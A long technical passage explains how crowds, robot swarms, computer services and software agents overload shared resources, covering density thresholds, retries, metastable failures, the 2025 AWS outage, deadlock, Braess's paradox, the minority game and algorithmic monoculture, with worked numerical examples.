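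Body size also shifts the thresholds. The pilgrims' speeds fit Weidmann's curve only after the researchers multiply the measured densities by 0.7, a correction they attribute to differences in average body area between countries. A density limit taken from one population could therefore be wrong by nearly a third for another.

Nobody can create such densities on purpose, but the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona produces them every year, apparently safely. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (*Nature*, 2025), Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the event in four different years, as more than 5,000 people gathered in a square about 50 metres by 20. The average density rose steadily to almost six people per square metre, with local peaks of nine, but the crowd's motion did not change steadily with it. At an average of 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre,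 groups of hundreds began to move together in slow loops, each taking about 18 seconds.

No music or signal set this rhythm. When a security team divided the crowd in two after the opening, both halves looped faster, and the period depended on the width of the space. Gu and colleagues found the same looping in videos from the start of the 2010 Love Parade disaster in Duisburg, where the density was about eight people per square metre. They conclude that such crowd movements are periodic rather than turbulent. This conflicts with the account of the 2006 crush, but the situations differ, since the pilgrims were heading across open ground to an entrance and the Pamplona crowd was standing in an enclosed square.

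The Pamplona threshold marks a change in how the crowd moves, not the point at which people die. That crowd spends about half an hour above four people per square metre each year. The threshold is useful as a warning because cameras can detect the looping while people are still moving by less than the width of a body. A similar warning sign appeared in the 2006 crush, where density multiplied by the variance of people's velocities passed a critical value at 12:19 and peaked as the accident began. Density alone would have been a poorer guide. In Pamplona, local speed didn't correlate with local density, so Gu and colleagues conclude that the flow-density curve does not apply to such crowds.

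### Robots that do better by wandering

Jams can also form without a bottleneck or pushing. Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, simulated robots that crossed a square arena to random destinations, each receiving a new one on arrival. Each robot always had the direction of its goal. It stopped moving forward whenever another robot was inside a 120-degree zone in front of it, but it could still turn on the spot.

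The robots move in short steps, and before each one a robot picks a heading at random around the true direction. The standard deviation of the heading, σ, measures how much the robot wanders, and σ = 1 means one radian, or about 57 degrees. With no wandering, robots that meet head-on stay deadlocked. With a little wandering, these small clusters break up, but the robots they release run into others until one large jam holds nearly the whole team and the team reaches almost no goals. Liu and colleagues call this the jammed phase. Above a critical σ, the large jam dissolves and traffic flows, which they call the dilute phase. The best σ is just above the critical value, because more wandering only lengthens the trips.

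The score is the number of goals that the whole team reaches per second. For n robots in the flowing phase it is

goals per second = n / (travel time + jam time),

where both times are averages per goal.

Travel time is easier to calculate. In a square arena of side L whose opposite edges connect, so a robot leaving on the left returns on the right, the average straight-line distance to a random goal is 0.3826L. A step at an angle θ to the direct course brings the robot closer to its goal by only cos θ times the step's length. The average of cos θ is exp(−σ²/2), so wandering lengthens the path by a factor of exp(σ²/2).

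In the main simulations, the side was 40 metres and the speed was 0.5 metres per second. A straight trip is therefore 15.3 metres long and takes 30.6 seconds. At σ = 1 the factor is 1.65, so the trip takes about 50 seconds.

Jam time is the number of stops per goal multiplied by how long each stop lasts. The number of stops is the density of other robots, times the steps needed to reach the goal, times the area the sensing zone covers in one step. With 30 robots at σ = 1, this comes to about six stops. To estimate how long a stop lasts, Liu and colleagues assume that two robots meet face to face and that both get free when either turns more than 60 degrees. At σ = 1, each robot has about a 30% chance of turning that far at each step, so the pair has about a 50% chance of getting free. A step takes one second, so the average stop lasts about two seconds.

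Six stops add 12 seconds to the 50 seconds a robot already needs per goal. At 62.5 seconds per goal, 30 robots together reach 0.48 goals per second. A robot alone in the arena, going straight, would reach 0.033 goals per second, so the 30 robots reach about as many goals as 15 would if none got in another's way.

The critical σ comes from a separate argument. Picture all the robots but one in a single round jam. If the free robot tends to run into the jam sooner than a stuck one can work its way around it and leave, the jam grows. If leaving is quicker, it shrinks. At the critical σ the two times are equal. A bigger team makes a bigger jam, which is easier to hit and takes longer to get around, so bigger teams have to wander more. For this arena the formulas give:

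| Robots | Critical σ | Travel time per goal (seconds) | Jam time per goal (seconds) | Goals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | 50 | 12 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 1.12 | 57 | 16 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 67 | 21 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 1.39 | 80 | 28 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 1.73 | 136 | 56 | 0.42 |

The best team has about 50 robots with σ at about 1.25, close to the best combination in the simulations. Output changes little near the peak, so a team of 40 or 60 robots loses less than 5%. Going from 30 robots to 50 makes the team two thirds larger but raises output by less than a fifth, so an operator who pays for each robot might well stop before the peak. Most of the slowdown in larger teams comes from longer paths, because robots spend more time on detours that prevent jams than standing in jams.

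Liu and colleagues then tried the rule on small wheeled robots. The trials took place at Eindhoven University of Technology, according to Harvard SEAS, the engineering school where Liu is a doctoral student. The arena was 1.2 metres across, and each robot received a message from an overhead camera when another was in its way. The robots sometimes stalled, slowed down as their batteries ran low, and stopped late because the messages took time to arrive. The main pattern still held. Output rose and then fell as either team size or wandering increased, and larger teams needed more wandering. In simulations with matching speeds and distances, the best σ was the same as in the trials for every team size except five robots, where it was 0.5 in the trials and 0.75 in the simulations.

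#### What a little information adds

Constant wandering is wasteful when a robot's path is clear. A reactive rule avoids most of this waste by having the robot head straight for its goal and pick a random direction only when something blocks it. Liu and colleagues compared both rules with a central planner, which plans routes one robot at a time and records each in a shared list so that later routes avoid earlier ones.

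The reactive rule reached about twice as many goals as constant wandering. It nearly matched the planner at low densities, but its best result was about 30% of the planner's maximum. Per second of computing time, however, the reactive rule reached 80 times as many goals as the planner at its best, and 1.6 times as many as constant wandering.

The ratio of 80 comes from simulations on one laptop, and its importance depends on what is scarce. A warehouse owner whose robots cost more than the computers would choose the planner for its threefold output. An operator of thousands of cheap devices with poor communications might be unable to use it. The planner was also simple and doesn't guarantee the best routes, so the reactive rule could be further behind the true optimum than the 30% figure suggests.

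Randomness helps here by breaking ties. Two robots that face each other and follow the same rule will keep blocking each other until one of them turns at random. Random waiting times can likewise separate programs that keep colliding. But randomness doesn't add capacity. These robots all had different goals and plenty of floor between them. If all 50 had been heading for the same spot, wandering might have loosened the crowd around it, but only one robot at a time could have occupied it.

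#### Where the theory fails

The formulas fail at high density because they count only collisions between two robots, while pile-ups of three or more become more common as the arena fills and take longer to clear. The estimate of the critical σ also overstates how much the robots need to wander, because it double-counts some of the difficulty of leaving a jam and ignores robots that free themselves by turning the long way round. For the 40-metre arena, the estimate has no valid solution above about 180 robots, although the simulations included teams of 256.

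None of this does much harm near 50 robots, where the theory and the simulations agree. They agree less well when the robots have a shorter or narrower sensing zone, because more robots can then share the floor and the best team is large enough that the two-robot assumption fails. The theory is therefore useful for estimating the best team size when that team is fairly sparse, but it is a poor guide to how badly an overcrowded team will perform.

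## Overload in computer systems, and how far it resembles a crowd

Adding robots to an arena eventually lowered the whole team's output because the robots got in each other's way. Programs take up no floor space, but they can also interfere with each other when they share data or a server. Engineers worked out the main mechanisms of overload without reference to crowds, so the comparison is useful only if it adds something to their explanations.

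### Why output peaks and then falls

Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, derives a formula for how a computer system's output changes as its owner adds processors. He calls it the universal scalability law. In the notation of *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), and with agents in place of processors, it is

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1)).

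C(N) is the output of N agents as a multiple of what one agent achieves alone. α measures contention, the time agents lose queueing for something that only one of them can use at a time. β measures coordination delay, the time spent keeping copies of shared data consistent. If both are zero, N agents do N times the work of one. Coordination delay grows faster than contention because it depends on the number of pairs of agents, which roughly quadruples when the number of agents doubles.

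Suppose an agent works alone for 19 seconds and then needs a shared booking record for one second, so it finishes a job every 20 seconds. If N agents all reach the record at the same moment, serving them takes N seconds and a full round takes N + 19 seconds. Now suppose each additional agent in the queue adds 4% to every service time, because the system has to reconcile one more copy of the record. The round then takes 19 + N + 0.04N(N − 1) seconds and completes N jobs. Dividing the number of jobs completed per second by the single agent's rate gives the law with α = 0.05 and β = 0.002.

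| Agents | Output with contention only (β = 0) | Output with both costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 22 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 6.6 |
| 60 | 15.2 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.9 |

With contention alone, output saturates: it approaches 1/α, or 20 times one agent's output, and never falls. With both effects, output peaks at N = √((1 − α)/β), which is about 22 agents, and then declines. Sixty agents produce slightly less than eight would, and removing 38 of the 60 would raise output by more than a third.

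Whether agents face this decline depends on what they do with the shared data. Gunther lists read-only queries among the tasks with neither kind of delay, and online reservation systems and database updates among those with both. Agents that only search a catalogue may therefore scale well, while the same number of agents changing the same bookings may not.

The derivation assumes the worst case, in which all requests arrive at once, so agents that stagger their requests do better than the formula predicts. Analysts usually estimate α and β by fitting the curve to measurements. A good fit shows that output declines but doesn't identify the cause.

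The formula has no variable for how hard each agent tries, so it describes a density threshold rather than the faster-is-slower effect. Gunther compares the coordination term to Brooks's law, a rule of thumb that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) applies the formula to robots and users too, and reports that almost nobody except Gunther has studied the region beyond the peak. In the formula, output depends only on the current number of agents. If that number drops from 60 to 22, output recovers at once, which often doesn't happen in real systems.

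### How retries multiply

Retry amplification is the extra load created when programs repeat failed or slow requests. It can be severe when several programs stand between an agent and the resource it needs. Suppose an agent calls a travel tool, the tool calls an airline's booking service, and the service queries a database. If the agent, the tool and the booking service each make up to four attempts, one request can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database calls. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives a similar example in which three attempts at each of five layers multiply the load by 243.

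Those totals occur only if every call fails. If each database call fails independently with probability p, the three layers together act like one client that keeps calling until it succeeds, up to 64 times. The average number of calls per request is then (1 − p⁶⁴)/(1 − p). This is 1.1 when 10% of calls fail, 2 when half fail, 10 when 90% fail and 47 when 99% fail. Retries add few calls when failures are rare and add the most when the database is close to failing completely. The formula understates the problem during overload, because failures are then no longer independent and an immediate retry meets the same queue as the first attempt.

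Even a small excess of demand can cause a growing number of retries. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's book on reliability, gives the example of a server that can accept 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100 new ones each second. It refuses 100 requests, which are sent again a second later along with the new ones, so it refuses 200, then 300, and so on.

When a server receives more requests than it can answer, its useful throughput depends on how much work it takes to refuse the excess. If refusing takes no work, a server that can answer 10,000 requests a second will keep answering 10,000. If refusing a request takes a tenth of the work of answering one, then at 20,000 attempts a second the server can answer only about 8,900.

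### The internet's collapse in 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes this as the first in a series of "congestion collapses" on the internet.

Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, had already named and explained the failure. Computers send data in packets and resend any packet that the receiver doesn't confirm in time. When load rises suddenly, the round-trip time can lengthen faster than the senders update their estimates of it, so they resend packets that are merely late. The copies fill the memory of the switching nodes, which start to drop packets. Eventually every packet crosses the network several times, and throughput falls to a small fraction of normal.

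Nagle writes that this condition is stable, and that his team at Ford Aerospace deliberately pushed its own network into it to check. He also warns that extra memory in the switching nodes makes the collapse worse. A longer queue delays the first dropped packet, but by then a larger share of the packets are duplicates.

Jacobson traced much of the problem to the timers. The standard advice was to wait about twice the average round-trip time before resending a packet. Round-trip times vary more as load increases, and he calculated that this wait was long enough only up to about 30% of capacity. Above that, senders would resend packets that were only delayed, which would add to the load. At 75% of capacity, the level during another collapse, he expected round-trip times to vary by a factor of sixteen.

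He also recorded two transfers between the same pair of machines, over the same path and at the same time of day. With the old software, the sender began with a burst of packets and sent nearly everything at least twice, and some of the data five times. Of the 20 kilobytes per second available, it used only about 7 (35%) effectively and wasted the rest on repeats. With the new software, the sender began with one packet and sped up as confirmations came back. It took two seconds to build up speed but wasted no bandwidth, and it averaged 16 kilobytes per second over the recording.

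This is a very clean demonstration of faster-is-slower, because only the sender's behaviour changed, and the more restrained sender delivered more than twice as much. One pair of recordings can't show how large the effect usually was, but the duplicates visible in the data leave little doubt about the mechanism. The crowd experiments have no equally direct record of what pushing wastes.

The eager sender in these recordings slowed itself down, but such senders can also harm others. Nagle reports that he repeatedly saw a few badly behaved computers congest a switching node by themselves and block unrelated traffic.

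### Overload that outlives its cause

Nagle's stable collapse is an early example of self-sustaining overload, or metastable failure. *Modeling Metastability*, by Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, calls such failures a relatively new phenomenon. On his engineering blog, Brooker (2021) says that Bronson and colleagues overstate the novelty of their framework and that control engineering, health care and operations research have long known similar problems. Nagle's memo supports Brooker's view that the phenomenon is not new, since it describes both the repeated work and the stable bad state. The newer work is more useful for explaining how failures that look different can have the same structure.

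In this framework, a system is stable if it recovers from any temporary overload. It is vulnerable if it handles its normal load but a large enough trigger can push it into a failure that continues after the trigger is gone. A feature that helps in normal times, such as retrying failed requests, usually sustains the failure.

A hypothetical server can complete 100 requests a second and receives 80. Clients that get no answer within one second try again, making up to three attempts in all. They don't cancel earlier attempts, and the server handles requests in order of arrival.

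If the server stalls for half a second, 40 requests pile up. No clients have to wait a full second, so none of them retry, and the spare capacity of 20 requests a second clears the backlog in two seconds.

The server does not recover from a five-second stall. Eighty attempts arrive in the first second, 160 in the next, and 240 in every second after that, because each request now leads to three attempts. When the server resumes, 960 attempts are waiting, which is nearly ten seconds of work. Every answer comes too late, so clients keep making all three attempts, and the backlog grows by 140 a second. Useful throughput is zero, even though the server is as fast as it was before the stall and still receives only 80 new requests a second.

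The overload continues only because the server still processes expired attempts. If it could discard them without using any capacity, all of its 100 completions a second would be useful. That is more than the 80 new requests a second, so the overload would fade.

Huang and colleagues derive a threshold for load, equal to a system's normal capacity divided by the greatest possible amplification. Below it, the system always recovers once the trigger has gone. In this example the threshold is 100/3, or about 33 requests a second. To end the overload without emptying the queue or adding capacity, an operator would have to bring new demand below 33 requests a second, even though the server handled 80 comfortably before the stall.

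Staying below 33 would leave two thirds of the server idle, so operators knowingly accept some vulnerability. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of the requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Its answers time out, so nothing refills the cache and the overload continues.

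In the cache example, the system loses capacity and doesn't regain it, even if nobody retries. Huang and colleagues describe a similar loop at Twitter. A longer queue took up more memory, so the servers spent more time on garbage collection (finding and freeing memory that programs no longer need). This slowed requests and lengthened the queue further. A load test on a busy day started the loop, and the share of successful requests stopped falling only after engineers cut the load several times.

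Crashes can also keep capacity low. Google describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 probably won't stop the crashes, because the few servers that have restarted have to handle the whole load and crash again. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy at any moment, the load has to fall to about 1,000 for the service to recover.

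These failures often start for reasons other than crowding. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, about 45% of triggers were engineers' errors or hidden software faults, and about 35% of incidents involved a surge in load. Nearly half of the incidents had more than one trigger. A forecast based only on the number of agents would therefore miss many failures, since a faulty update can halve capacity while demand stays the same. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose combining queueing models, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable, and they work through a simple example.

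### Amazon's outage in October 2025

A self-sustaining overload can arise without a crowd of impatient users, as happened in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two automatic processes that update the same address records interfered with each other at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October. This left the record for DynamoDB, a database service, empty, so other programs could no longer find it. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

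Customers still couldn't start new virtual servers. The program that manages Amazon's physical machines has to keep a lease on each one by checking it every few minutes. These checks needed the database, so many leases had expired during the fault. Once the database was back, the program tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the renewals timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The summary calls this "congestive collapse".

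The engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other remedies, they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program, which emptied its queues. By 5:28 a.m. every physical server had a lease again, three hours after the original fault had ended.

The system that sends network settings to new virtual servers then had a large backlog and didn't return to normal speed until 10:36 a.m. An ordinary queue could explain that delay, but some servers also went into use before their settings arrived, failed automatic health checks, and kept dropping out and coming back. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system, which then triggered the removal of working capacity. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

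This outage fits the computing account of overload better than the crowd account. The program at the centre of it was following its normal procedure for expired leases, and the overload didn't require any outside client to send more requests. The outage still caused more than delays. Some callers to businesses that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or couldn't connect.

### Deadlock

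Deadlock, which needs no overload, can occur only if four classic conditions all hold:

1. Only one agent at a time can use each resource (mutual exclusion).
2. Agents keep what they have while they wait for more (hold and wait).
3. Nobody can take a resource away from the agent that holds it (no preemption).
4. The agents form a circle in which each waits for something that the next one holds (circular wait).

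Breaking any one condition prevents deadlock. In the earlier example of the last airline seat and the hotel room, agents cannot end up waiting on each other in a circle if every agent must reserve flights before hotels, because an agent without a seat never holds a room.

Holds that expire break the third condition, but if both agents lose their holds and start again at the same time, they can block each other indefinitely while looking busy. Random waiting times can separate them, as random turns separated the robots.

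Adding agents makes deadlock more likely because it creates more pairs that can block each other. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deadlocking in a given hour, independently of the others, the chance of at least one deadlock in that hour is about 0.4% with ten agents and 39% with a hundred.

A deadlock can also lead to an overload. Google warns that a server can fail its health checks while part of it waits for a lock, which is a temporary exclusive right to use some data. Other servers may then have to take over its work.

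### Testing the analogy condition by condition

Pastor and colleagues argued that the faster-is-slower effect requires separate bodies under a driving force, a constriction, friction that holds clogs together, and energy that breaks them up. Each has a rough counterpart in software.

Requests correspond to people in a crowd, but the force with which people push is harder to match. A person who pushes harder is still one person, whereas a program usually pushes harder by sending more requests. Crowd researchers can study how fast people want to move separately from how densely they are packed. On a server, both appear as offered load, which makes it hard to distinguish a faster-is-slower effect from a density threshold.

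A bottleneck service corresponds closely to the door. The main difference is that a queue of requests can reduce a server's capacity, as it did at Twitter, whereas a crowd doesn't change the width of a door.

Friction has two counterparts in computer systems, held locks and wasted work. A held lock, like an arch of people at the door, lets nothing through until it gives way. Wasted work doesn't interrupt the output. After the five-second stall in the example, the server still sends 100 answers every second, but all of them are useless. Pastor and colleagues detected clogs by timing the gaps between people. Their method would show a healthy flow on this server, so an operator has to measure useful throughput directly.

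Even so, both can get worse as the pressure rises, which is the most important property of friction here. More attempts and shorter timeouts increase the share of wasted work. In the booking-record example, each additional agent in the queue made every agent occupy the record for longer.

Timeouts correspond to the energy that clears clogs, but this is the weakest of the four matches because timeouts can also sustain a clog. A client that stops waiting releases the memory and connections it was holding, much as vibration broke the arches of glass beads. However, the client often then sends another request, whereas vibration doesn't add beads. Amazon Builders' Library warns that if clients set the timeout too low, a small slowdown can cause a complete outage because they start retrying every request. The danger is greatest when nearly all requests take about the same time, since a slight delay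 then pushes most of them past the limit together.

Almost any queue has separate items and a bottleneck, so sharing those two features is weak evidence that a computer system behaves like a crowd. The analogy depends on whether pushing harder wastes capacity, and in computer networks it plainly can. Jacobson's recordings are arguably better evidence for faster-is-slower than any experiment with people, because the results from Navarra and Melbourne conflict. Gershenson and Helbing's general conditions don't include friction, and they suit software better than the four physical conditions do.

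None of the numbers from crowds apply to servers. A server has no equivalent of a door width of 80 centimetres or a density of four people per square metre. The safe load of 33 requests a second had to come from the server's capacity and the number of attempts.

### What does not carry over

Operators of an overloaded service can refuse or delete requests, but crowd managers can't do that to people already in a packed corridor. When Amazon's engineers restarted machines to empty the queues, they discarded a list of tasks that the program could create again. Deletion does more harm when a request represents a payment or an urgent message, and a refused client may try again immediately.

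They can also add capacity during the failure, whereas nobody can widen a door during an evacuation. In the example with three attempts per request, raising the server's capacity above 240 requests a second would end the overload. But this takes time, and new servers can fail as soon as they start, as Google's crashing service shows. The added capacity must also be the right kind, since extra memory only made the collapse that Nagle described worse.

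Requests in a queue don't push on each other as people in a packed crowd do. If the queue is served in order of arrival, a new request delays only those behind it, and a long wait doesn't harm the requests at the front. Harm in software can still spread as it does in a crush, but it spreads through services that depend on each other. The callers who got busy tones probably didn't know about the database whose address record had gone missing.

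Software can also multiply its own demand easily. A person pushing at a door has limited strength, gets tired, and may give up. An agent can open a hundred connections or keep trying all night, and its user may never notice. In the first section's example, 1,000 agents together used all of the booking service's capacity by sending 100 requests a second. If ten of those agents, or 1 percent, each started checking ten alternatives every second, they would add another 100 requests a second and double the load.

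## Why sensible individual choices overload a shared resource

Agents can overload a service by sending it many requests each, or just one each if they all have good reason to choose the same service. Game theorists call this a congestion game, in which each player chooses an option and every option gets worse as more players choose it. Theorists usually look for an equilibrium, where nobody can do better by switching alone, but the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

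### A shortcut that lengthens every journey

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can slow down every driver on a network. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) gives an example with 4,000 drivers who all have the same start and finish. One route goes through town A and the other through town B. The roads from the start to A and from B to the finish are narrow, and the travel time on each, in minutes, is the number of cars on it divided by 100. The other two roads are wide and each always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, 2,000 to each route, so every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

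Now a road opens from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in 40 minutes. Others follow until all 4,000 drivers use the shortcut. Each narrow road then takes 40 minutes, so every journey takes 80. Nobody switches back, because either of the old routes would take 85.

Each driver judges their own interests correctly but ignores the delay that switching causes to others. The last driver to switch saves five minutes but adds a hundredth of a minute to each of nearly 4,000 other journeys, a total of about 40 minutes. The shortcut could be slightly useful if exactly 500 drivers took it, because the average journey would fall to 64.7 minutes. But those 500 would arrive in 45 minutes while everyone else needed 67.5, so more drivers would join them.

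Chung, Young and Zhao prove in *Braess's Paradox in Expanders* that the paradox occurs in a large class of well-connected networks, and they note that most real networks are well connected in a similar way. This suggests that the paradox is less rare than researchers have usually thought, though the proof doesn't measure how often it affects real traffic.

### How large the loss can be

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) prove in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that selfish routing takes at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total travel time if delays are linear, meaning that each extra car on a road adds the same amount to its travel time. The proof also assumes that each user is a negligible part of the traffic, that the amount of traffic is fixed, and that traffic has reached equilibrium. The 4,000 drivers stay a little below this limit, since their 80 minutes is 1.24 times the lowest possible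 average of 64.7 minutes. In Roughgarden and Tardos's version of the network, the shortcut raises the travel time from 1.5 to 2, a ratio of exactly 4/3.

When delays can rise more steeply, there is no limit on how many times longer selfish choices can make the average wait. Suppose agents choose between a service that always takes one second and another that takes x^p seconds, where x is the share of agents using it. The second service is never slower than the first, so all the agents choose it and wait one second. With p = 1, an even split would cut the average wait to 0.75 seconds, so the selfish average is 4/3 of the best possible. With p = 10, sending 79% of the agents to the second service would cut the average to 0.28 seconds, so the selfish average is 3.5 times the best possible. With p = 100, it is 18 times the best possible.

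Queues have steep delays of this kind. The mean delay in the first section, 1/(μ − λ), grows without limit as arrivals approach capacity, so the 4/3 guarantee doesn't cover the booking service. For delays in general, Roughgarden and Tardos prove only that the total delay under selfish routing is no more than that of the best possible routing of twice as much traffic. This bound is of little use for a busy system, because if demand exceeds half of total capacity, twice as much traffic would not fit and the bound puts no limit on the delay.

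### When no forecast can be right

Braess's drivers settle into a stable pattern, but the players in a problem that Arthur (1994) describes in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* may never do so. The problem was inspired by El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They know past attendance but not one another's plans. Any forecast that everyone acts on is wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes.

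Arthur simulated people who each had their own small set of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60, but the weekly numbers kept fluctuating. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer, and individuals kept switching between the two groups. If everyone had the same set of rules, they would all trust the same forecast, and attendance would be either 0 or 100 every week.

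Challet and Zhang simplified the problem in 1997 into the minority game. An odd number of agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each agent knows which side won each of the last m rounds. It has two or more strategies, each a table that gives a choice for every possible run of m results, and it follows the one that would have done best so far. Moro, in *The Minority Game*, compares the swings with those of agents that flip coins. The outcome depends on the number of possible runs, 2^m, divided by the number of agents:

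| Memory of 301 agents | 2^m divided by agents | Swings in demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0.013 | Much larger than with coin flips |
| 7 rounds | 0.43 | Smaller than with coin flips |
| 15 rounds | 109 | About the same as with coin flips |

A memory of two rounds allows only 16 different tables. If 301 agents hold two each, there are on average about 38 copies of each table, and all agents following the same table make the same choice. *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* attributes the difference from random play to this sharing of tables.

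The minority game therefore has a kind of density threshold, set by the number of agents relative to the variety of strategies available. When agents remember seven rounds, demand swings least at about 250 agents. Adding agents without adding variety pushes the game into its crowded phase. *Minority Games* (2008) reports that the variance of demand (the average squared distance from its mean) grows with the square of the number of agents in this phase. In the less crowded phase, it grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

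### Seven agents and two places

Coin flips make a useful baseline because they require neither intelligence nor communication. Suppose seven agents want to use a service that has room for two of them in each round. If each tries with probability 2/7, independently of the others, the average number of attempts is exactly two. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the general formula for the chance that more than C of N agents try:

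P(overload) = 1 − Σ (N choose a) pᵃ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵃ, summed over a = 0 to C.

With seven agents and two places, chance alone overloads 32% of rounds, even though demand matches capacity on average. Agents can reduce this risk by being more cautious. If each tries with probability 1/7, overload falls to 6.5% of rounds, but the share of rounds in which nobody uses the service rises from 9% to 34%.

Correlated choices do worse than independent ones because they make demand more variable. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is

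Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With independent choices ρ is zero and the variance is 1.4. If all seven agents always choose alike, ρ is one and the variance is seven times as large:

| | Independent choices | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with more than two attempts | 32% | 29% |
| Rounds with no attempts | 9% | 71% |
| Places filled per round, if the service admits two and refuses the rest | 1.54 | 0.57 |
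| Places filled per round, if too many attempts spoil the round for everyone | 0.90 | 0 |

In this case, correlation slightly lowers the chance of overload, although Mori and Johnson argue that it raises it. The damage appears in the other rows, because identical agents leave the service empty most of the time and then all arrive together. The last two rows also show that overload is much less serious if the service can refuse the excess using few resources.

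In large populations, even a weak correlation between agents' choices makes demand much more variable. Suppose 1,000 agents share 100 places and each tries to take one with probability 0.1. If they choose independently, demand has a standard deviation of about 9.5. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of agents raises this to about 31, so a safety margin of two standard deviations would need 63 spare places instead of 19.

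Agents that act together in groups have a similar effect. Johnson (2026) points out in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that each group's contribution to the variance depends on the square of its size. Seven agents in one group count as 7² = 49, groups of three, three and one count as 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, and seven independent agents count as 7.

### Choosing alike without communicating

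Agents that share a decision procedure make correlated choices even if they never exchange messages. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

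If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on a list that may be wrong. Its own evaluator would give it an independent opinion, which has some value even if it is less accurate. If the algorithm is just accurate enough to offset this advantage, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method. Both firms would still do better if neither used it, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, each firm does best by using it whatever its rival does, although both would do better if they both used their own evaluators.

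Kleinberg and Raghavan call this a type of Braess's paradox. The firms in their model lose quality rather than time, so the model shows how a shared procedure can hurt its users but doesn't show that it causes queues.

The loss in quality also has a limit if each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. Under this assumption, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best possible total value is at most twice what the firms get at equilibrium. Their model is more general and allows any number of firms and sources. If sources can violate the assumption without restriction, the loss has no limit.

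This reassurance doesn't apply to congestion. A firm that loses its first choice immediately takes the next candidate, so no job stays empty, but when a busy server refuses an agent, the agent may have to wait for the next round while another server is idle. This happened to the 16 agents in the simulation by Ezaki and colleagues.

Variety also has a drawback if it means using worse models. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find that there are informational reasons to prefer several algorithms to one, provided each is about as good as the one they replace.

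### When information makes things worse

*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) shows that better information can make journeys slower. Drivers can take longer after learning about an extra road, even though the road was always there. If traffic is counted in thousands of drivers and time in tens of minutes, one of the paper's examples has a group of 3,250 drivers and another of 1,000. Both groups know a direct road, and each also knows a two-part route of its own. At first every journey takes 25 minutes.

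The larger group then learns about the first half of the smaller group's route, which connects to the second half of its own. About 1,500 of its drivers switch to this combination. Their traffic slows the first half, so the smaller group moves to the direct road, which most of the larger group was already using. Every journey now takes 27.5 minutes, including those of the drivers who received the information.

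Acemoglu and colleagues also identify the networks where newly informed drivers can never lose in this way. These are chains of one or more parts, and within each part every route has at least one road that no other route uses. Few real road networks meet this condition, but it is met by a set of separate servers that all do the same job, so learning about one more server can't make agents slower at equilibrium. This also holds if each job passes through several such sets in turn, such as search, booking and payment. The guarantee disappears if agents can also send the whole job to a single service, because that service corresponds to the direct road in the example.

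Separate servers can still perform badly if the information about them is old. Suppose two servers can each complete 100 requests a second, and agents send 160 a second in total. A status page shows the length of each queue but updates only every ten seconds, and every agent picks the server with the shorter queue. All 160 requests a second go to one server, which falls behind by 60 a second and has a backlog of 600 when the page updates. The agents then all switch to the other server, where the same thing happens.

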